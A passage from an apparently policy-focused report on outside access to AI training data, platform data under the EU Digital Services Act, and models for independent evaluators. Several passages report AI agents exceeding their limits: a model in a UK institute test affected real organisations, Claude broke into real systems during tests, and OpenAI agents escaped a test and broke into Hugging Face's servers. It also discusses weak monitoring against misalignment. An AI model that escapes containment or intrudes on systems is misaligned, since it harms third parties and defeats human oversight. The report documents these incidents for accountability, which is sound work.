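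The Wikipedia comparison has the same weakness. An article about 2023 contains new names and dates, to which an older model will assign a low probability even if it was trained on neither group of articles. The test may therefore be detecting the age of a text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that "blind" methods, which sort the texts without using the model, can do far better on such benchmarks than the published tests.

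A fair trial needs seen and unseen texts from the same distribution, so that they differ only in whether the model trained on them. Duan, Suri and colleagues ran one in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), using the open Pythia models and held-out parts of their public training data. Weijia Shi, first author on the Min-K% paper, was a co-author. In most settings, the tests barely beat guessing. Large models usually see each text only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so a single text leaves little trace. Unseen texts also share many phrases with seen ones.

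Wang and colleagues found a fair way to test methods for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. It works on any open model that comes with its training data and saved intermediate versions. They take a version saved partway through training and compare the texts used just before that point with those used just after it. Both groups come from the same shuffled data, but the saved version has learned from only the first. The team has tested half a dozen published methods this way on Pythia and OLMo models.

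Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues achieved the best result of 2025 under fair conditions in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and compared the target model with both groups. This beat guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. Few outsiders could use the method on a commercial model, because they would need samples from the secret training set and a lot of computing power.

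Tests work better on fine-tuning data, because developers often train on these smaller datasets several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses only the positions where the model's first guess is wrong. If the model trained on the text, the correct token's probability will have risen even there. The tester compares the fine-tuned model with the original, so the method suits open-weight models that someone has adapted. Like Min-K% Prob, it needs log probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which most commercial APIs do not return.

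Weak evidence from single texts can add up. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift towards testing whole datasets for this reason. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.52, which is useless for one article. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average scores for articles the model trained on and articles it didn't differ by about 0.07 standard deviations. A newspaper could detect this difference with about 3,100 published articles and 3,100 comparable unseen ones, but it would struggle to find the unseen ones. Unpublished drafts might do, but they differ from finished articles, so a gap in scores might reflect that difference rather than training.

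Getting a model to recite a text is more convincing evidence that it was trained on that text. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages from it at least half the time. No model does this by chance, although it could have learned the words from copies or quotations elsewhere. Failure to recite a text proves very little, since models memorise only a small part of their training data.

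A low Min-K% score also cannot show that test questions were absent from the training data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used the score to support such a claim about its own benchmark, but printed the decision rule backwards, so that a high score counted as a sign of unseen text. Even with the rule stated correctly, the test could not have established whether the questions were in the training data, because its accuracy is close to chance.

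### The European summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, nine days after the European Commission published the mandatory template. The template has fields for public datasets, licensed and other private data, crawled websites, user data and AI-generated data. Developers must also describe how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content. For crawled sites, larger companies should list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content.

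Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The Commission gained the power to enforce the requirement to publish them in August 2026, and many more appeared. By early December, the tracker on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models whose required summaries the lab could not find. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

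OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) 30 July, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after it launched the model in the EU. Developers are supposed to publish these summaries at launch. In the seven-page summary, OpenAI ticked the largest size band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", and named one public dataset, Common Crawl. It filled the field for the most relevant domain names with categories such as "legal and government resources". For the question of whether it had commercial licences from rights holders, it ticked "other" rather than yes or no.

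OpenAI was not unusual. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version they used. Anyone who knew the version could search Common Crawl's public copies for a particular page.

The table compares OpenAI's summary with what an auditor would need.

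| Question | In OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on this book or article? | Common Crawl, without a version; categories of website | A searchable index, or at least a list of domains and dataset versions |
| Did it train on my personal data? | A statement that filters reduce personal information | A search for a name or address |
| Were there images of child abuse? | Measures that "may include" matching against known illegal files | The number of matches found and removed |
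| Whose language and views dominate? | "Strong English coverage" | Amounts of text by language, country and source |
| Did test questions leak into training? | Nothing specific | A search for the questions and close copies |

The AI Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive rather than technically detailed, so companies can reasonably leave out an index of documents. This does not explain the missing domain names, which have their own field in the template. Smaller developers have shown that fuller answers are possible. The AI Accountability Lab gives its highest grades to open projects such as the French company Pleias and Switzerland's Apertus, while GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. However, the open projects have less to hide from competitors, and the grades depend on the lab's own criteria.

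The Commission will not check the summaries against the underlying data, according to Mondaq, though it can act on complaints. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had published no summary, and that it can fine violators up to 3% of annual turnover.

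### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The act covers systems released since 2022 and lists 12 topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

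OpenAI's filing, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI mentions "trillions of tokens" and acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted works and personal information. The filing names no dataset, not even Common Crawl, so an auditor learns less from it than from the European summary.

xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited disclosure the next day. It argues that California is taking its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and using terms too vague to follow. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms and had not shown what was distinctive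 about its own data. On free speech, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough for an injunction.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers must still comply. The judges are deciding only whether to suspend enforcement against xAI while the lawsuit continues, but their reasoning could reach further. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling on compelled speech could undermine other AI disclosure laws.

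xAI's trade secret argument is stronger against a detailed law than against this one. If OpenAI's five paragraphs satisfy AB 2013, compliance gives rivals almost nothing. If California insists on much more, the summaries will become more useful to auditors and the trade secret claim more plausible.

Voluntary disclosure remains incomplete. The Stanford-led Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators. In its latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 the year before. Stricter indicators and the addition of secretive companies such as xAI and Midjourney may explain some of the fall. Training data was among the weakest areas. IBM scored 95, and Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) identifies it as the only company that both described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it and gave outside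 parties such as auditors access to it.

### Inspection under court supervision

Lawsuits have allowed a few outsiders to see training data. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it agreed on rules for an inspection at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to show identification, sign a visitors' log and accept a confidentiality agreement. They could not bring phones, cameras or their own computers. They could take notes on a computer OpenAI provided and carry the notes out, but could not copy training data into them.

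In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI gave the publishers' experts virtual machines, separate computing environments on a larger system. The experts had to write their own programs to search the training data for their clients' articles, and spent more than 150 hours on the work in November 2024. OpenAI's engineers then erased the programs and results from one machine. They recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure or file names, so the publishers could not use it to trace where their articles had gone. The publishers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested.

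An inspection also depends on what the company has kept. OpenAI had deleted two early collections of books in 2022, before the authors sued.

Litigation can reveal far more than a public summary. Authors who sued Anthropic established that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion. The ruling depended on where Anthropic got the books and which copies it kept, which no membership test could have shown.

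Courts open training sets only to the parties in a dispute, and only for questions that bear on it. Researchers studying bias cannot get access this way, and confidentiality orders prevent the experts who inspect the data from publishing most of what they find. The judges who ordered OpenAI to hand over ChatGPT conversations imposed similar limits.

### What an open training set allows

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the weights, code and training data of its OLMo models. Its search tool, OLMoTrace (2025), finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data, which contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. To make this fast, the developers sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps. In one example,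 the developers found a line in the training data identical to a calculation in the model's correct answer to a competition maths problem.

Such an index lets an auditor search for a novel, a person's address or a leaked test question, and count the matches. The auditor can also remove suspect documents and retrain a small model to see whether a fault disappears. An exact search misses paraphrases, and a match does not prove that the model relied on that document for its answer. But the search does show whether the exact text was in the training data, which membership tests often fail to determine.

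Open data also allows outsiders to find harm that the developer has missed. LAION-5B is a public list of links to more than five billion images, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, trained on parts of it. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used automated filters to pick out likely child abuse images and compared them with databases of known material. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and child protection organisations helped confirm many of them. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version the following year. Publishing everything also carries a risk, because anyone could have used the list to find the images before LAION withdrew it.

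OpenAI could not release GPT-5.2's training set in this way because the set includes partners' private archives and users' conversations. But Common Crawl's pages are already public, so OpenAI could name the versions it used without releasing any private text.

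## Legal rights of access to platform data

In principle, researchers can get data from the largest platforms in the EU without a lawsuit. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, listed 28 such services in November 2026.

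Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to a platform for public data, meaning posts and other material that anyone can see on it. Under Article 40(4), they apply to a national regulator for data that only the company can see, and the regulator can order the platform to provide it. Either way, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU. These include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health and children (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

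### Public data

Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can request access under Article 40(12). They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what the project needs. The platform must then give access without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. But the platform decides whether an applicant meets the conditions, and this has led to many of the refusals and delays described earlier.

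The act does not define "publicly accessible", so platforms also have a lot of influence over how much data they share. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit that measured the effect. They ran fake accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, and recorded every post the platforms recommended to those accounts. They then requested the same posts through the platforms' research tools.

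Meta's follower thresholds excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. New posts took up to four days to reach the tools, so Stories and live streams, which disappear after 24 hours, never reached them. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they broke TikTok's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's website sent a user's browser 186 items of information about each post, but its research API offered only 32. The items that Meta and TikTok withheld were largely records of their own decisions, such as moderation labels and signs that the company had made a post less prominent.

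Artificial accounts may not see what ordinary users see, so the exact percentages may not apply more widely. But the pattern is bad for monitoring misuse, because a researcher studying fraud would particularly want posts that reached a million people before TikTok removed them, and those are among the least likely to be in the data.

### Non-public data

The conditions for non-public data are stricter. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, meaning a university or another body that mainly does research and works on a non-profit or public-interest basis. Most campaign groups and newspapers don't qualify. Applicants must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

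The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers can request, for example, records of which posts individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, results of experiments with new features, and archives of moderated posts. Each platform must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may also request data that is not listed. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September lecture in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, judged the catalogues superficial so far. Researchers therefore have to guess what a company records before they can ask for it.

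A platform can object that it does not have the data, or that providing it would create a significant weakness in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request. Under the delegated regulation, commercial interests can justify stricter conditions on access but do not automatically justify a refusal. For example, the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure enclave, where they can analyse the data but not copy it out.

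The regulation also bars platforms from hindering research by making vetted researchers delete or refresh their data, or by restricting their use of standard analysis software, unless the regulator's order includes such a term. TikTok's old rule that API users must refresh their data every fifteen days would therefore need the regulator's approval.

### From application to data

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the earliest applications for non-public data. Their three-person team wanted to study how influencer marketing and paid live streams promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts they could not get reliably through TikTok's API, and for non-public material such as posts users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

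The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the Commission's application portal opened. Its members worked at Dutch universities and applied through the Dutch regulator, which could give only a non-binding opinion. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had the authority to decide because TikTok's EU headquarters is in Ireland.

Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members worked at universities, because the documents were not in one of the authority's official languages. It had also given too little detail about its independence, its security measures, why it needed the data for the period requested, and how it would publish results without exposing personal information.

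Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application like a grant proposal, although it was a legal filing that someone could challenge in court, and submitted it before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. This is reasonable for such sensitive data, but it favours large universities that employ these specialists.

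The table shows the full procedure, including the steps that would have followed an approval.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| The regulator orders the platform to give access | By a date the regulator sets |
| The platform asks for changes to the order | 15 days |
| The regulator rules on those changes | 15 days |
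| The platform asks for mediation if it disagrees | 5 working days |
| Mediation begins, if the regulator agrees to it | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days |
| The platform confirms that it has given access | 3 working days |

If access had to wait until mediation ended, the time limits would add up to 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. Mediation does not bind the regulator, which can shorten the wait by declining it. But a platform can also go to court, and Irish broadcasting law allows appeals against the regulator's order, according to Mondaq.

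Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller reported that they had approved none as of 16 September. The normal deadline of 80 working days had passed for all 49 by around 10 September, though regulators may have extended some deadlines. The approval rate could well improve as applicants learn from the early failures.

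### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. Bekavac and Palmieri attribute €40 million of this to failures on researcher access. The Commission found that X had interpreted eligibility too narrowly, handled applications poorly, given researchers too little data for too short a time, and forbidden them to collect posts independently. X asked the EU's General Court in February 2026 to annul the decision.

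The appeal did not suspend X's duty to comply. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's revised action plan, which gives the company six months to provide free access, faster decisions and "appropriate volumes of data". An outside auditor will then examine the changes. The European Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in the audit. The Commission still accepted the plan, after telling X how to implement several points.

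X also promised to state in its terms that they do not forbid eligible researchers to scrape public posts. This should free those researchers from the damages that the terms set for large-scale scraping. Bekavac and Palmieri caution that the promise gives researchers no right to scrape and that X could still block their programs. They want the auditor to compare the data researchers receive with what users see. An auditor who checked only that X had an application form and a fee waiver could approve a research API with the same gaps as Meta's and TikTok's.

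On 24 October 2025 the Commission published preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also breached Article 40(12), because their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can respond before the Commission reaches a decision. As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list of enforcement actions showed no final decision on these findings.

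Researchers have also tried to enforce the DSA themselves. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin, asked a court there to make X provide public data before Germany's federal election in February 2025. The court granted an interim order but lifted it after the election. DRI sued again over data on Hungary's April 2026 election, and a higher court in Berlin ruled in its favour in February 2026. If other courts rule the same way, researchers could sue X in their own country instead of Ireland, where X has its EU headquarters. But according to Peers, EU case law has not settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA in court.

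### Who and what Article 40 leaves out

Article 40 does not apply to services with fewer than 45 million EU users. Telegram and Discord, for example, are not on the Commission's list of designated platforms. A researcher who follows a scam from Facebook to a Telegram channel has no right under Article 40 to the Telegram data. To follow it across several designated platforms, the researcher must apply separately for data from each.

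Reddit used to be below the threshold, but it now reports 57.2 million monthly EU users, and the Commission designated it on 31 August 2026. It has until January 2027 to comply. After it closes its public API in March, it will still have to give eligible researchers access to public data. A login requirement could weaken this right if Reddit argued that posts behind a login were no longer public. Bekavac and Palmieri want a definition of public data that platforms can't narrow in this way.

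According to Weller, researchers outside the EU can apply for non-public data, but only to study risks inside the EU. A team in Nairobi could request data on how TikTok affects German elections but not on how it affects Kenyan ones. If the project sends personal data to Kenya, the team and TikTok will also need a legal basis for the transfer.

Article 40 has no special provision for journalists. A reporter at a non-profit newsroom might get access to public data by meeting the research conditions, but one at a commercial newspaper would struggle to show independence from commercial interests. The *New York Times* reporters who counted Grok's sexualised images might therefore not have qualified, although their work concerned the kind of harm the DSA covers.

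### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT on the same day as Reddit. The DSA has no category for AI models, so ChatGPT is legally a very large search engine. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quoted a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct users to websites. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were built into a social network, as Grok is. X is already designated, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok there in January 2026. Anthropic's Claude is not on the list of designated services.

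OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Researchers will probably learn little about ChatGPT from the right to public data, because most conversations are private. The right to non-public data could be much more valuable. A vetted researcher might ask for a sample of conversations to measure how often ChatGPT gives voters false information, or for the results of OpenAI's experiments with new safeguards.

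Regulators have not yet had to decide how far this right extends. OpenAI would have good privacy grounds for demanding strict conditions on access to conversations, and could cite trade secrets if a researcher asked for training data. The delegated regulation also allows a company to object that the requested data do not exist. This could defeat a request for log probabilities on new test prompts, which do not exist until someone runs the prompts. OpenAI would find it harder to withhold stored reasoning traces on that ground. Article 40 may therefore help researchers examine what ChatGPT has done, but it is a poor way to get new tests of the model.

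### The UK, the US and EU copyright law

Other laws and proposals differ in whether they make a platform supply data or only protect researchers who collect it themselves.

| Rule | Who could use it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(12) | Academic and non-profit researchers | Public data from the platform |
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Non-public data on a regulator's order |
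| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Researchers whom ministers define in regulations | Data for research into online safety |
| US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (proposed) | Researchers with approved projects | Data from large platforms and protection for some scraping |
| EU copyright exception for research | Research and cultural heritage organisations | Permission to copy works for analysis |

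The UK act gives ministers the power to make online services share information with independent safety researchers. Before researchers have a right of access, ministers must consult and then decide who qualifies, which data they can get and how to enforce the rules. In September 2026, Boutopoulou, who works on a publicly funded taskforce on data access, was still arguing for better access in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Her example is a package of protections for teenagers that Meta had agreed to introduce in the United States and that the UK government expected it to extend to British users. Without Meta's data, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the protections work.

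US senators from both parties introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and 2023, but Congress passed neither version. The US National Science Foundation would have reviewed research proposals, and platforms would have had to supply data to the projects it approved. The bill would also have protected researchers and journalists from some lawsuits over collecting public data if they followed privacy rules. This protection would have covered people whom Article 40 leaves out, and would have helped even when a platform's official data were incomplete.

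EU copyright law already gives researchers some protection. Article 3 of a 2019 directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (analysing them by computer to find patterns). Contract terms that forbid this are unenforceable. Commercial AI developers have to rely on a separate exception, which copyright owners can opt out of. The vetting rules for non-public platform data use the directive's definition of a research organisation, so the same universities can generally use both the research exception and the vetting process.

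The research exception permits copying but does not require a platform to provide anything. A platform can still take measures to protect its servers, and may argue that someone who evaded a login or a block did not have lawful access. The exception can also help people who build training sets. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied it to LAION, the non-profit behind the image list described earlier, when a photographer sued over a copied picture. The court found that the exception applied even though companies might later use the list to train commercial models.

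### Privacy, cost and free speech

Platforms argue that their data are too sensitive to entrust to researchers. For public posts, Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X had sold equivalent access commercially. That reply does not apply to non-public data, such as a record of everything a person watched. The Cambridge Analytica data came from a researcher's app, so a university affiliation is not enough protection. Article 40(4) addresses this by requiring applicants to show how they will protect the data and letting the regulator keep the data in a secure enclave.

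Platforms also have to pay for building catalogues and research tools, and for any mediation they request. These costs are probably small for companies with tens of millions of users, but universities and regulators may find the process harder to afford. Ireland's regulator is responsible for 17 of the 28 designated services, so most applications go to one authority in a small country. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that weak applications delay everyone else's.

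Critics of the DSA, including X and the US government, see it as a means of censorship. They fear that researchers will find lawful but unpopular posts and that regulators will then press platforms to remove them. In December 2025 the US State Department imposed visa bans on a former EU commissioner and four campaigners, including the head of CCDH. It accused the five of pressuring American platforms to suppress speech.

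Article 40 does not let researchers remove content, but the concern has some basis because the delegated regulation describes their findings as potentially valuable for enforcement. The same access can also expose censorship. A vetted researcher could request a platform's archive of moderated posts and measure how often it took down lawful speech, which outsiders cannot do from the posts that remain.

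## Access to AI models by agreement and by law

The Digital Services Act may let researchers request records of what ChatGPT has done, but outsiders have no general right to test a model before its release, read its raw reasoning or inspect its developer's internal documents. AI companies grant this access by agreement, choosing who receives it and often controlling some of what the recipient can publish. New laws are starting to limit that discretion, though mostly for the benefit of governments.

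### Programmes for outside researchers

The easiest access to get is free use of the ordinary API. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic runs a similar programme for research on AI safety. At 2.5 cents a request, as in the earlier GPT-6.1 Sol example, $1,000 pays for 40,000 requests, which is enough for the loan audit or for one test for an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

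Researchers propose their own projects and can usually publish without the company's approval, but the company decides which projects to support. The credits reduce the cost of black-box tests but don't allow deeper ones, because recipients generally see only what paying customers see.

### What evaluators receive

Even specialist evaluators often start with the API. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. It could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. It concluded, partly from a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. As models become too capable for the available tests, evaluators depend more on what the developer tells them.

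Some agreements therefore include documents and access to staff. When METR (2025) first reviewed an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, it received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

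Government institutes have tested models without their usual safeguards, which lets them measure what a model can do rather than what it refuses to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test, of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

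That incident and others at a private evaluator led Anthropic to pause outside cyber tests of unreleased models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic sets conditions for resuming them. Evaluators should by default run the model in a sealed environment without internet access, check beforehand whether it can escape, and monitor its reasoning and actions as it works. These precautions are sensible, but a small university team may struggle to afford them.

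The table compares four arrangements.

| Evaluation | What the evaluator received | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | Raw reasoning traces | OpenAI had to approve METR's report |
| AISI on Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | The model without its cyber safeguards | AISI published its own incident report |
| METR on Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
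| METR at Anthropic's offices, from October 2026 | Company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto, but can redact some kinds of information |

Under its arrangement with OpenAI, Apollo Research could read o3's raw reasoning, but it wrote the study jointly with OpenAI's researchers, so the company had a say in the wording.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's internal report

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk reports and keeps a fuller one. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Its reasons are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if it had. The safeguards include automated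 review of models' past actions inside the company and barriers that block certain actions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the safeguards and Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

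The internal version contained examples, withheld from the public by Anthropic, that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would therefore have trusted one of the main safeguards too much. The finding will matter more as models improve, because their limited ability will no longer be reassuring and Anthropic will have to rely more on monitoring.

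Although METR had deeper access, the public cannot check its judgement because the examples remain secret. Anthropic could also have blocked the review's publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic requested only minor changes, none of which altered their conclusions. The severity of the published review supports this, but a company could use the same veto to suppress worse findings.

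Preparing for an outside review can also expose problems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and finding three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

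### Evaluators inside the company

Five days before METR published its October review, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

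The new terms had an early test in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

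*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

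A rounded number concealed little from competitors in this case. The redacted evidence may have been much more useful to them, and outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic redacted the right amount. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. METR's assessment supports her argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so other experts might reasonably have reached a different verdict.

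SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises the more basic objection that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no power that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors would probably exclude some of these evaluators.

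METR's published work is evidence against the suspicion that it simply approves what Anthropic does. Besides the October review, METR found in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But SE Gyges is right about METR's limited power. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners act for a regulator that can compel a bank to cooperate, while METR has only an agreement. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

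Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It wants them to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Its other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a large consultancy. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it sells services built on Claude, so it has an interest in the model's reputation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

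Evaluators also depend on employees who will answer their questions. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an open letter a week later, the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, denied mishandling sensitive information.

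OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had shared.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three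 for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts may be partly true, because an employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it something the agreement does not cover. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators, and the public evidence does not show whether the three researchers broke a clear rule. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, METR and other evaluators could keep their formal access to OpenAI but get more guarded answers. An agreement that states in advance which staff may discuss which subjects would protect both the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

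### Safe harbours

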